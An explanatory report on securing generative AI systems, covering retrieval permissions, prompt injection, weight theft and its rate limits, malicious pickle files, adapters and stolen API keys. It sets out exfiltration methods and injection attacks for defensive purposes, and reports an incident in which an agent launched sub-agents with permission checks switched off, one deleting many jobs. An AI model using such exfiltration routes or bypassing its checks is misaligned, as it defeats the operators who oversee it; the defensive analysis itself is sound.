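# Security controls for generative AI: who can reach a model, what it may retrieve and what it may reveal

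## What a generative AI application contains and who might misuse it

A generative AI application is software built around a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that make it up, which hold no reliable information about a particular company's contracts, customers or plans. Companies therefore connect models to their own documents, email and databases. They usually do this through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, introduced RAG in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

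A shared drive lets only the people on a file's access list open it. These lists are harder to apply to an AI assistant, which writes new text from many files. The company has to control who can reach the model and its files, which documents the model may read for each person, and what its answers may reveal.

A manufacturer's assistant might, for example, search 100,000 passages from product sheets, contracts, meeting notes and email. One source is a confidential restructuring plan that proposes closing the northern sales office. Only the board and a small project team may read it. The collection also includes email from customers and suppliers, so people outside the company add to it every day. A sales employee innocently asks, "What is changing for customers in the northern region next quarter?" Because the question is close in meaning to the restructuring plan, a search that ignores permissions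 could easily put the plan near the top of its results.

### From sign-in to answer

The employee first signs in. This step, called authentication, establishes who the person is and normally uses the company's existing accounts. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, PowerPoint and related programs, applies the sign-in rules the customer has configured. These can include multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, and a rule that only devices meeting company policy may connect.

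Before the question arrived, software had split every document into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as one unit. Mu and colleagues explain that chunk size is a compromise, since large chunks blur the central point and small ones break up the meaning. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to its document-search service, gives a default of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), with each chunk overlapping the next by 400. If the files are long, 100,000 such chunks cover about 40 million tokens of text, and nearly every sentence appears in two chunks. If only one of the two carried a permission, anyone could reach the sentence through the other.

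Next, an embedding model turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The embeddings went into a vector database, which stores them and finds the ones closest to the embedding of a query. An older search tool from OpenAI used 256 numbers per chunk by default. At four bytes per number, the embeddings for the manufacturer's whole collection would take up about 100 megabytes, which fits on any phone. Their small size makes them easy to copy, and an attacker who does so can sometimes reconstruct the original text (embedding inversion).

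When the employee presses enter, the application may reword the question to suit the search, and then makes an embedding of it. The database compares this embedding, $q$, with each stored one, $d$, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. OpenAI gives the example of the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the query but scores 65% on meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake has a 40% overlap in words but scores only 28% on meaning. This kind of search will find the restructuring plan even if the plan shares no words with the employee's question.

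Many systems also run a keyword search, and a second model, the reranker, then ranks the best candidates more precisely. OpenAI's service returns at most ten results by default, and developers can raise that limit to 50. For the sales employee, confidentiality therefore depends on which ten of the 100,000 chunks the search returns.

The application now combines the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved chunks into the context, which is all the text the model gets for one answer. Ten full chunks make 8,000 tokens. The model generates an answer from the context, and an output filter, a program or model that inspects the answer, may block, redact or replace it. At this point Copilot runs security, compliance and privacy reviews, along with what Microsoft calls responsible AI checks. Then the answer appears on the employee's screen. According to Microsoft, the related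 Copilot Chat also logs each interaction for audit. These logs are useful after an incident, but they are also another place where sensitive text may be stored. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) lists query logs among the parts of such a system that can expose information.

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of this sequence as two functions. A retriever $R$ takes the query $q$ and the collection $D$ and returns a few passages, $D_q = R(q, D)$. A generator $G$, the language model, takes the query and those passages and returns the answer, $y = G(q, D_q)$. Neither function takes the user's identity as an input, so the sales employee and the chief executive would get the same ten chunks if they typed the same words. To give them different results, a developer has to add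 permissions, for instance by replacing $D$ with the part of the collection that the user may read.

### Deciding who may read what

Authentication establishes who the employee is, and authorisation determines what that person may do. The basic record of who may read a document is its access control list, which names the permitted users and groups. These lists should follow the principle of least privilege, which gives every person and program only the access their task requires. An assistant working on the sales employee's question should therefore be able to read only what that employee can read. Microsoft says Copilot's access is limited to the signed-in user's permissions. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to retrieval in general, with a design rule that the assistant holds no credentials of its own.

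Companies usually write these lists by role, such as "sales" or "HR", rather than by person. Under this scheme, called role-based access control, each person gets the permissions of their role, and a manager's role can inherit those of the roles beneath it. Databases and operating systems have long used it, but *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) warns that it does not carry over easily to a model that generates text.

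Attribute-based access control is more flexible. As Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it for the US standards institute NIST, the system decides whether to allow a request by checking attributes of the person, the document and the requested operation, and sometimes the circumstances, against a policy. For example, the manufacturer could let sales staff open price lists for their own region, from a company laptop, during the current quarter.

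Some access decisions depend on a relationship that a job title doesn't show. An account manager may read the file of a customer she looks after, while a colleague with the same title may not. Thornton and colleagues tested rules of this kind in an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which gives 2,520 possible pairs of reader and document. Leaving aside one public document, the person's role was on the document's list of permitted roles in 602 pairs. In 367 of those, the clinic's policy refused access because the person had no assignment to the patient or employee whom the record concerned. A check on role alone would have allowed access in all 367. Because the clinic was invented, the proportion is weak evidence about real hospitals, but any hospital has doctors who are not a given patient's doctor. Access to the restructuring plan likewise depends on membership of the project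 team, which doesn't correspond to any job title.

### The confused deputy, and why the model cannot do the checking

Correct access lists don't help if the program that fetches documents has more authority than the person it works for. Such a program can become a confused deputy, an old term in computer security for a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident behind the name, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

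Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the billing information was lost. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permissions and the user's, and to the lack of any way to state which one a request relied on. Adding exceptions did not help much. The last time he wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. His preferred remedy was a capability, an object that identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so that the user's output could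 go only where the user was entitled to write.

An assistant that searches through one service account with read access to all 100,000 chunks is in the same position as the compiler. The sales employee cannot open the restructuring plan, but the assistant can still retrieve it because the search uses the service account's permissions.

Leaving the search as it is and instructing the model never to discuss the plan with sales staff would not reliably protect the plan, because a language model has no separate channel for rules. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model does not distinguish between instructions and data. It processes both as text from which to predict the next token. Databases do make that distinction, so developers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which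 text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will fully fix the problem. Anything in the context can shape the answer, even if the model doesn't quote it. If the plan is among the ten chunks, a reply that customers in the north "may want to confirm their new contact person" would reveal a good part of it.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often nine models withheld what they should in 125 simulated office tasks. In each task the model wrote to a colleague or an outside party on a user's behalf, with searches that by default returned four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not get. At least one forbidden item got out in 15.8% of cases with DeepSeek-R1, the lowest rate, and in 50.9% with Grok-3, the highest. DeepSeek-R1 also delivered only 53% of what recipients needed,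 so its low rate was partly due to incomplete work. GPT-5's rate was 27.8%. An added instruction to withhold sensitive information lowered it to 21.3%, but also reduced the share of needed material delivered from 93% to 81%. When users listed the sources the model should draw on, GPT-5's rate nearly doubled. A language model did the grading and agreed with human graders 83–91% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Still, an access check that fails in one case out of five is not usable, and the company could not tell in advance which case would fail.

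Complicated policies make matters worse. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark of invented organisations, OrgAccess, on which GPT-4.1 struggled once several access rules interacted.

A model could instead write the access lists ahead of time and leave enforcement to ordinary code. Thornton and colleagues tried this on their clinic with seven model configurations. The models judged document sensitivity fairly well, matching the human label on 78–86% of documents, but their lists of permitted roles matched on 23–80%. Some of that shortfall may be reasonable disagreement, since the standard was one annotator's policy. That can't explain why between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed when the researchers labelled the same documents five times with identical requests. They argue convincingly that a document's text can show that it is a psychiatric record, but somebody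 has to decide who may read it, and the text often doesn't record that decision. The enforcing code reproduced the human policy in every case, but it would also enforce a wrong label.

### Four adversaries

Someone might try to obtain the restructuring plan or corrupt the assistant's answers. Which controls help depends on what that person can do.

| Adversary | Adds content to the collection | Questions the assistant | Reads stored data directly | Changes permissions or settings |
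|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Yes, for example by email | No | No | No |
| Ordinary user | Usually | Yes | No | No |
| Curious hosting provider | No, by assumption | No | Yes | No, by assumption |
| Insider with administrative rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The outsider has no account. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) assumes such an attacker, who can influence what the system retrieves but cannot tamper with the model, the developer's instructions or the application. At the manufacturer, this could be anyone who knows an employee's email address. The system chunks and embeds the outsider's message like any other, and retrieves it when someone asks a relevant question. The message may contain false information, or instructions meant for the model (indirect prompt injection). The outsider does not see the answer, so stealing the plan also requires a way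 to get it out, such as an assistant that can send email. To limit the damage, David C passes on the rule that a model processing a party's content should have its privileges reduced to that party's. An assistant reading a supplier's message would then have no more power than the supplier. Researchers have put far more effort into attacking this entry point than into defending it. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 42 papers whose main attack plants content before retrieval, and four whose main defence works at the same point.

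The sales employee is an ordinary user with a valid account, who can ask as many questions as the system allows and see every answer, but can't see the system's inner workings. Arzanipour and colleagues divide such users by what they already know. Someone who has heard the restructuring project's code name can ask specific questions to find out whether a document about it exists (membership inference), while someone who has heard nothing has to guess what to ask about. An employee doing normal work can also find the plan by accident if the search lets it through.

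A hosting provider can read data without tricking the assistant. The documents, the vector database and the model usually all run in a cloud, and Palanisamy and colleagues note that questions, retrieved passages and the numerical representations of text may all be exposed to the company running it. A "curious" provider runs the service correctly but looks at the data passing through it. The manufacturer's access control lists do not stop it, because they govern requests made through the application and the provider can read the underlying storage. Moving the search onto the manufacturer's own machines reduces the exposure, but if the model stays in the cloud, the retrieved chunks are still sent there with every question.

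The last threat is an insider with administrative rights, who can add a name to the plan's access control list, switch off the output filter, read the logs or copy the vector database. The strongest attacker in Arzanipour and colleagues' scheme can inspect the model's internals and also knows the data. An outside criminal who steals an administrator's password gains the same powers as the insider. Checks inside the assistant do little against either of them, since both can bypass it and reach the stored files directly, including the model's weights.

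## Controlling access to stored model files

The stored files need separate controls because an administrator can reach them without going through the assistant. Which files most need protection depends on who trained the model. If the manufacturer runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, and has tuned it with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on company documents, then the adapter needs the most protection because a thief could already download the rest. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models but doesn't release the files, so the model weights are the most important files for it to protect.

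Someone who steals secret weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot suspend their account, log their use or filter the output. They can also retrain the model, and Google DeepMind (2025) warns that access to the weights makes it possible to remove most safeguards. Checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training, carry much the same risk. A late checkpoint performs almost as well as the finished model, and one from before safety training may never have learned to refuse anything. Stolen training data exposes the documents it contains, and an attacker who can alter the data can corrupt the next model. Stolen logs expose any confidential text quoted in the model's answers, and a competitor with enough of those answers can train an imitation of the model.

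Restricting access to files cannot protect some secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by the American research institute RAND, covers the methods and design knowledge behind a model, which are spread across code, messages and people's heads. Someone can pass on some of this knowledge in a short conversation.

### Who can open the files

A company first has to find every copy of the model files. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker says that researchers sometimes still have weights on their laptops, though AI developers will probably confine them to data centres. The company then removes people's permanent read access and gives it only to the service that loads the model. An engineer who needs the files requests temporary access, which a colleague has to approve. Someone with one stolen password therefore also needs a second person's consent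 or a second stolen account. This helps only if colleagues read the requests before approving them.

In May 2025 Anthropic said it protected its weights with more than 100 controls, including approval by two people. Its February 2026 risk report describes ten notable ones, about half of which deal with stolen logins. Staff sign in with hardware security keys, which defeat fake login pages because they work only on the genuine site. Only approved company devices can connect to systems that hold weights. Privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour, and sensitive operations fail if the request comes from outside approved network locations, so a stolen session should be useless on the thief's own computer. Employee machines run only pre-approved software. Other controls prevent anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, separate sensitive networks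 from ordinary ones, and search the combined logs for unusual activity.

These measures do less against the people who work with the weights. Anthropic puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its protections, defining them as insiders who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. That definition includes every engineer who can use the approval procedure, so the company doesn't claim to be able to stop them.

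AI agents need the same restrictions as staff. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next report, recounts how an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. No monitoring covered these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that could confirm it. The company says newer controls would very likely have blocked the bypass. Unmonitored copying of model files could be harder to notice than a deletion, because the originals stay in place.

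*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the strictest published design for isolating weights. It is a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. Everything that reads the weights directly runs inside a "weight enclave", a group of machines in a single building with as little software as possible. Code must pass testing and be digitally signed before it can run there. Researchers work outside the enclave, on a wider network that also has no connection to the internet. The manufacturer doesn't need a building like that, but it can apply the principle cheaply by keeping email, web browsers and access to the open internet off the machine that loads its adapter.

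### Limiting outbound traffic

Weights are unusually large for something worth stealing, and defenders can use this. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or $8\times10^{12}$ bits. If the network lets out 100 megabits per second, copying it takes

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{8}\ \text{bits per second}}=80{,}000\ \text{seconds}\approx 22\ \text{hours}.$$

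Copying a terabyte of model files out of a network at 1 megabit per second takes about 93 days. The delay is useful if someone is watching the traffic and can cut the connection. Anthropic introduced limits on outbound transfer rates in 2025 and called them preliminary. It expects the limits to become low enough that a thief would find it very hard to finish copying the files before being detected, even after breaking through most other defences.

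A thief can steal model weights faster by compressing them first. An operator needs a compressed model that runs fast straight away, but a thief can unpack it later and retrain it to repair the damage. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) took advantage of this difference in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They split the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a learned table, and then did the same with the remaining error. After unpacking the model, they retrained it on ordinary text.

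Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Random weights with the same retraining scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give, so the knowledge came from the compressed file. They call this 16-fold compression, counting from 16 bits per parameter. The terabyte model already uses only 8 bits per parameter, so it would shrink about sevenfold, and the 93 days would become 13.

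A model with 7 billion parameters did much worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, although the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. They suspect that larger models compress better, and suggest that one with 70 billion parameters might go down to 0.1 bits per parameter. They based that estimate on how closely the unpacked numbers matched the originals and never tested how well the model answered questions, so a hundredfold reduction is still a guess. A sevenfold reduction is a sensible assumption for planning.

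Splitting the transfer defeats a limit that applies to each connection or account separately. A hundred connections at 1 megabit per second would move the terabyte in 22 hours. A limit on the total leaving the building doesn't have this weakness, but a company that serves customers has to let their answers out, and answers can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who has broken into the server, opened many fake customer accounts and hidden pieces of the weights in the replies to them. The theft then takes

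$$T=\frac{M\times c}{E\times N\times s}$$

days, where $M$ is the size of the model in bits, $c$ the fraction left after compression, $E$ the bits sent to each user per day, $N$ the number of fake accounts and $s$ the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, up to 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of up to one tenth. At the upper limits, the formula gives these times:

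| Daily output per user | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, the thief who uses only text succeeds 0.2% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it. These assumptions favour the thief, because 200,000 fake accounts is a large number and 32-fold compression goes beyond the level at which the small model kept nearly all of its score. The daily chance of detection also stays the same however much data the thief moves, a limitation Brown and colleagues acknowledge. The table is more useful for comparing kinds of output than for predicting how long a real theft would take. Adding one image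 per day speeds up the theft 51-fold, more than the assumed compression does.

Brown and colleagues suggest keeping image and voice generation on separate machines, so that only text has to leave the server that holds the language model's weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that the server release a message only in reply to an incoming request, and that the operator check the senders' identities.

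Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. They then tested an older proposal to rearrange the weights regularly, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. This doesn't change how the model works, but a standard mathematical procedure can undo much of the rearrangement. They recovered a useful layer this way, although rebuilding a whole model was much harder. A watermark was more promising. It took 0.1 seconds to write a 128-bit mark recording when and where a copy was stored, and they could read it without error after further training. The mark can help trace a theft but can't prevent one, and they didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

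None of this stops someone from physically removing a disk. Brown and colleagues exclude that case from their threat model. The design by Thiergart and colleagues requires large transfers to travel on encrypted physical media, which also need guarding.

### Keys that only approved hardware receives

Encrypted weights are useless to someone who steals the disk without the key. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so it needs the key, and an administrator of that computer could copy it. Hardware attestation makes it possible to release the key only to a machine that can prove what software it is running.

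The proof relies on a secret signing key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of each program it loads, and changing even one character of a program changes its fingerprint. A separate key server sends the machine a new random number, which the chip signs together with the fingerprints and returns. The server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the fingerprints match a list of approved software, and that the random number is the one it just sent, which prevents reuse of an old response. If all three checks pass, the server sends the decryption key, encrypted so that only this machine can open it. If an administrator installs an altered program to copy the weights, its fingerprint won't match the list and the server won't send the key.

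Attestation can also protect against the curious hosting provider, whom access control lists can't stop, but the protection depends on where the weights are decrypted. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model, to decrypt them internally and encrypt everything it sends to other chips. Today's products don't go that far. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor, so a flaw there can undermine both. Commercial suppliers also exclude physical attacks from their security promises, and a hosting provider has physical access to the hardware.

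Attestation also verifies only which software is running, so the key server will release the key to approved software even if that software has a bug. Thiergart and colleagues add that an attacker might combine permitted operations to leak data, and that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

### RAND's security levels and what AI companies have reached

The most widely used scale for weight security comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report sorts attackers by resources and defines five corresponding security levels. Level 1 stops amateurs and level 2 stops professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to hold against cybercrime syndicates and some insiders, and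 level 4 against most operations by capable states. Level 5 should withstand a state's top-priority operations, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their task force wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

RAND's scale describes what a defence should withstand, and a company's commitment to a level isn't evidence that it has reached it. Google DeepMind's April 2026 safety framework sets Security Level 2+ for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes this as RAND's level 2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. OpenAI's framework advises encrypting unreleased weights in transit, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

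Anthropic has described its controls in more detail. In its February 2026 report, it claimed protection against most attackers outside government but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* keeps that exclusion and says that no leading developer can currently stop such attackers. The public version lists ten controls but blacks out caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well those controls work, though there are good reasons to hide weaknesses from attackers.

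Outside reviewers rated OpenAI and Anthropic slightly lower. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, told the newspaper that neither fully meets that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. The lack of access may affect whether Anthropic belongs just above or just below level 3, but it matters less for the main finding that the company is vulnerable to state hackers, since Anthropic itself says it can't stop a determined state.

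In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. An attacker who breaks in should still face further barriers before reaching the model weights. The incident is a reason to design those barriers on the assumption that someone will get past the outer defenses.

### Model files that run code

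A company that downloads a model also has to protect its own systems from the file. Many older model files use pickle, the Python programming language's standard way of saving objects. Loading a pickle file runs its instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which can include a call to almost any function on the computer. If an attacker has added an instruction that starts a program, that program runs before anyone has asked the model a question. It has all the permissions of the software that loaded the file, which makes that software another confused deputy. At the manufacturer, the program might be able to read the adapter, the document store and the passwords that connect them.

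Scanning files for dangerous instructions helps, but attackers can get around it. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The site's scanner failed to flag the models' deliberately broken pickle files, but Python ran the harmful instructions at the start of each file before reaching the broken part.

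A safer option is a file format that contains no executable code. Hugging Face's safetensors format stores a short header, which gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, which the loader simply reads into memory. PyTorch, the most common software for building models, still loads its older pickle files, but since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has by default rejected pickle instructions that aren't on a short approved list. Earlier versions offered the same restriction as an option, but researchers found a way around it, and users had to upgrade to be safe. Some models also come with separate Python code, and a safe weight format doesn't protect a company that agrees to run it.

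A safe format doesn't show who made the file or whether someone has changed it. To show both, the publisher computes a fingerprint of every file in the model and signs a list of the fingerprints. Before loading the model, the company recomputes the fingerprints and checks the signature against the publisher's identity. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The signature has to cover the settings and any accompanying code as well as the weights, because an attacker could alter anything it leaves out without being detected. A valid signature doesn't show that the model is harmless, since a publisher can sign a model that it has trained to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase.

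### Leaked models and exposed servers

The best-known leaks of model weights came through people who had permission to hold them. In February 2023 Meta began to share its LLaMA models with researchers whose applications it had approved, but it had no technical control over what they did with the files. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. In January 2024 a compressed, watermarked copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Neither leak required the slow transfer that traffic limits are meant to catch, because the files had already left the developer's network.

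Companies that run models themselves sometimes leave the server open to the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, accepts connections only from the same computer by default and doesn't require a password. If an administrator changes the network setting so that colleagues can use it, and no firewall blocks outside traffic, anyone on the internet can list the models, send them prompts or delete them. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries. Most of them probably run models that anyone can download, so the count is weak evidence of stolen secrets. The danger is greater if a server also holds a private adapter or is connected to company documents.

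### Adapters trained on restricted documents

An adapter may look harmless because it is small and contains only numbers. The usual kind leaves the model's own weights alone and adds a correction to some of them. If $W$ is a square table of weights with 4,096 rows, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The original table holds 16.8 million numbers, and the correction needs only 131,072, or 0.8% as many. That is still enough to store facts and sometimes whole sentences from the training documents. If the manufacturer trains an adapter on the restructuring plan, the model may tell a sales employee about the northern office without retrieving anything. A permission check on retrieval can't help, because no document leaves the collection.

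The adapter therefore needs restrictions at least as tight as those of the documents behind it. If it learned from a set of documents $T$, and $R(d)$ is the group of people who may read document $d$, then the people who may use the adapter are

$$R(\text{adapter})=\bigcap_{d\in T}R(d),$$

those who may read every document in the set. Adding the restructuring plan to a training set of ordinary sales material would shrink the permitted group to the board and the project team. The same rule applies to anyone who can copy the file. Traffic limits won't stop them, since an adapter of 40 million numbers at two bytes each takes up 80 megabytes and passes through a 1-megabit connection in 11 minutes.

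To give more people a useful assistant, the manufacturer can train a separate adapter for each clearance level. The adapter for all staff is trained only on documents that all staff may read, the managers' adapter is also trained on management files, and the board's adapter may be trained on everything. After sign-in, ordinary code looks up the employee's level and loads the matching adapter on top of the shared model. The sales employee's answers then come from weights that were never trained on the plan, so no prompt can extract it from them. This works only if the shared model wasn't trained on restricted documents either and the server never carries a board member's conversation over into someone else's.

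Levels work well when each one includes everything below it, but project teams and departments overlap. With ten groups, there are 1,023 possible combinations of memberships, and each might need its own adapter. AdapterSwap, a method that Fleshman and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by training one adapter for each part of the collection, so ten groups need ten adapters. When a question arrives, it combines only the adapters the person is entitled to use. After deleting a document, the company has to retrain only the adapter that learned from it.

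Changes in permission are harder to handle. When an employee leaves the project team, the code can immediately stop loading that team's adapter for them. But if the board restricts a document that all staff could read, the company has to withdraw the general adapter and retrain it without that document. Until it does, everyone who can use the old adapter may still be able to extract the document's contents.

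## Controlling access to a running model

Someone who can't copy the weights or the adapter may still be able to query the model. The provider decides who may query it and how often, but even an authorized customer can learn something about the model from its answers.

### Keys, quotas and identity checks

Programs usually reach a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), which accepts a prompt and returns an answer. Each request includes an API key, a long random string the provider issued to one customer. The provider uses the key to find the customer's account, check that the account may use the requested model, and add the request to the bill. Anyone who has the key can send requests as that customer.

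The manufacturer should therefore keep its key on the assistant's server and out of any program that runs on employees' computers. A short-lived credential is safer. The server proves its identity to the cloud platform, receives a token that works for perhaps an hour, and requests a new one when that expires. If a programmer accidentally copies the token into a public code repository, it will probably have expired before a thief finds it. However, a thief who has taken over the server can keep requesting new tokens.

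Quotas limit what a thief can do with a working key. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. A thief who generated 100,000 tokens a minute for a 48-hour weekend would produce 288 million tokens and leave the customer with a bill of $14,400. If the thief had stolen an access token that expired after an hour, the bill would be $300. A quota of 5,000 tokens a minute would limit the weekend's bill to $720, but the assistant may need more than that on a Monday morning. A quota high enough for the busiest hour would still let a thief run up a large bill over a weekend, so a monthly spending limit also helps.

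Before issuing an API key, a provider can ask for a phone number, a payment card, company documents or a live check of the applicant's face. Every check puts off some honest customers. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

Determined buyers get past these checks. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the resellers who provide it there. They supply foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents. If that fails, agents travel to poorer countries and recruit people to complete the verification in person. Customers pay as much as 70–90% less than the official price, partly because the resellers collect free sign-up credits and sell logs of the questions and answers. If an employee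 of the manufacturer bought access this way, the reseller could sell any company text they entered.

### Staged access and Claude Mythos Preview

Under staged access, a provider first offers a new model to a small group of vetted users and admits more later. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could use the model before attackers had anything similar. Participants included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, along with roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026). They could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code.

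Anthropic invited organisations individually and had no public waiting list. Approved organisations could use the model through Anthropic's API or through cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to AI models. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. That makes about 200 in all. An outsider could gain access with a working key stolen from any of them.

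*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the restricted launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 and suggests that publicising a model's dangers while withholding it is also a way to promote it. Even if that is true, the head start is no less useful to the organisations that got one.

By September 2026 Anthropic was offering a newer model in two versions. The public one, Fable 5.1, declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other Claude models. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with those safeguards relaxed, and only vetted organisations can use it. Because a customer's safeguards now depend on vetting, a stolen Mythos key is more valuable to a criminal than a Fable key.

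### How stolen keys defeat these controls

Microsoft documented a case of this kind on its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* (2025) reports that a network Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources. Its members used the credentials to enter the accounts, altered what the services would do and resold the access. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* adds that the members gave buyers detailed instructions for making illicit material, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. The buyers' requests went through an intermediary server, according to Malpedia's *Storm-2139*, an entry in a catalogue of cyber threats.

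The keys were genuine, so the provider's check accepted them. The real customers had already passed any identity checks, and the thieves' requests counted against those customers' quotas. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and named four of them the following February. According to Security Affairs, some members of the group had by then built the tools, others had adapted and supplied them, and users had made the images.

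Customers can make a stolen key less useful by restricting what it may do. If the manufacturer's key worked only for a text model and only from the company's network addresses, a gang wanting to make images would have no use for it. The company should also search public code for its keys and cancel any it finds.

### What output scores reveal about a model

A paying customer can sometimes work out part of a model's design from its answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to commercial models using ordinary API access (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

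Just before a model chooses the next token, it has condensed the whole prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden vector $g(p)$. Its last layer is a matrix $W$ with $h$ columns and one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives every token a score:

$$z = W\,g(p).$$

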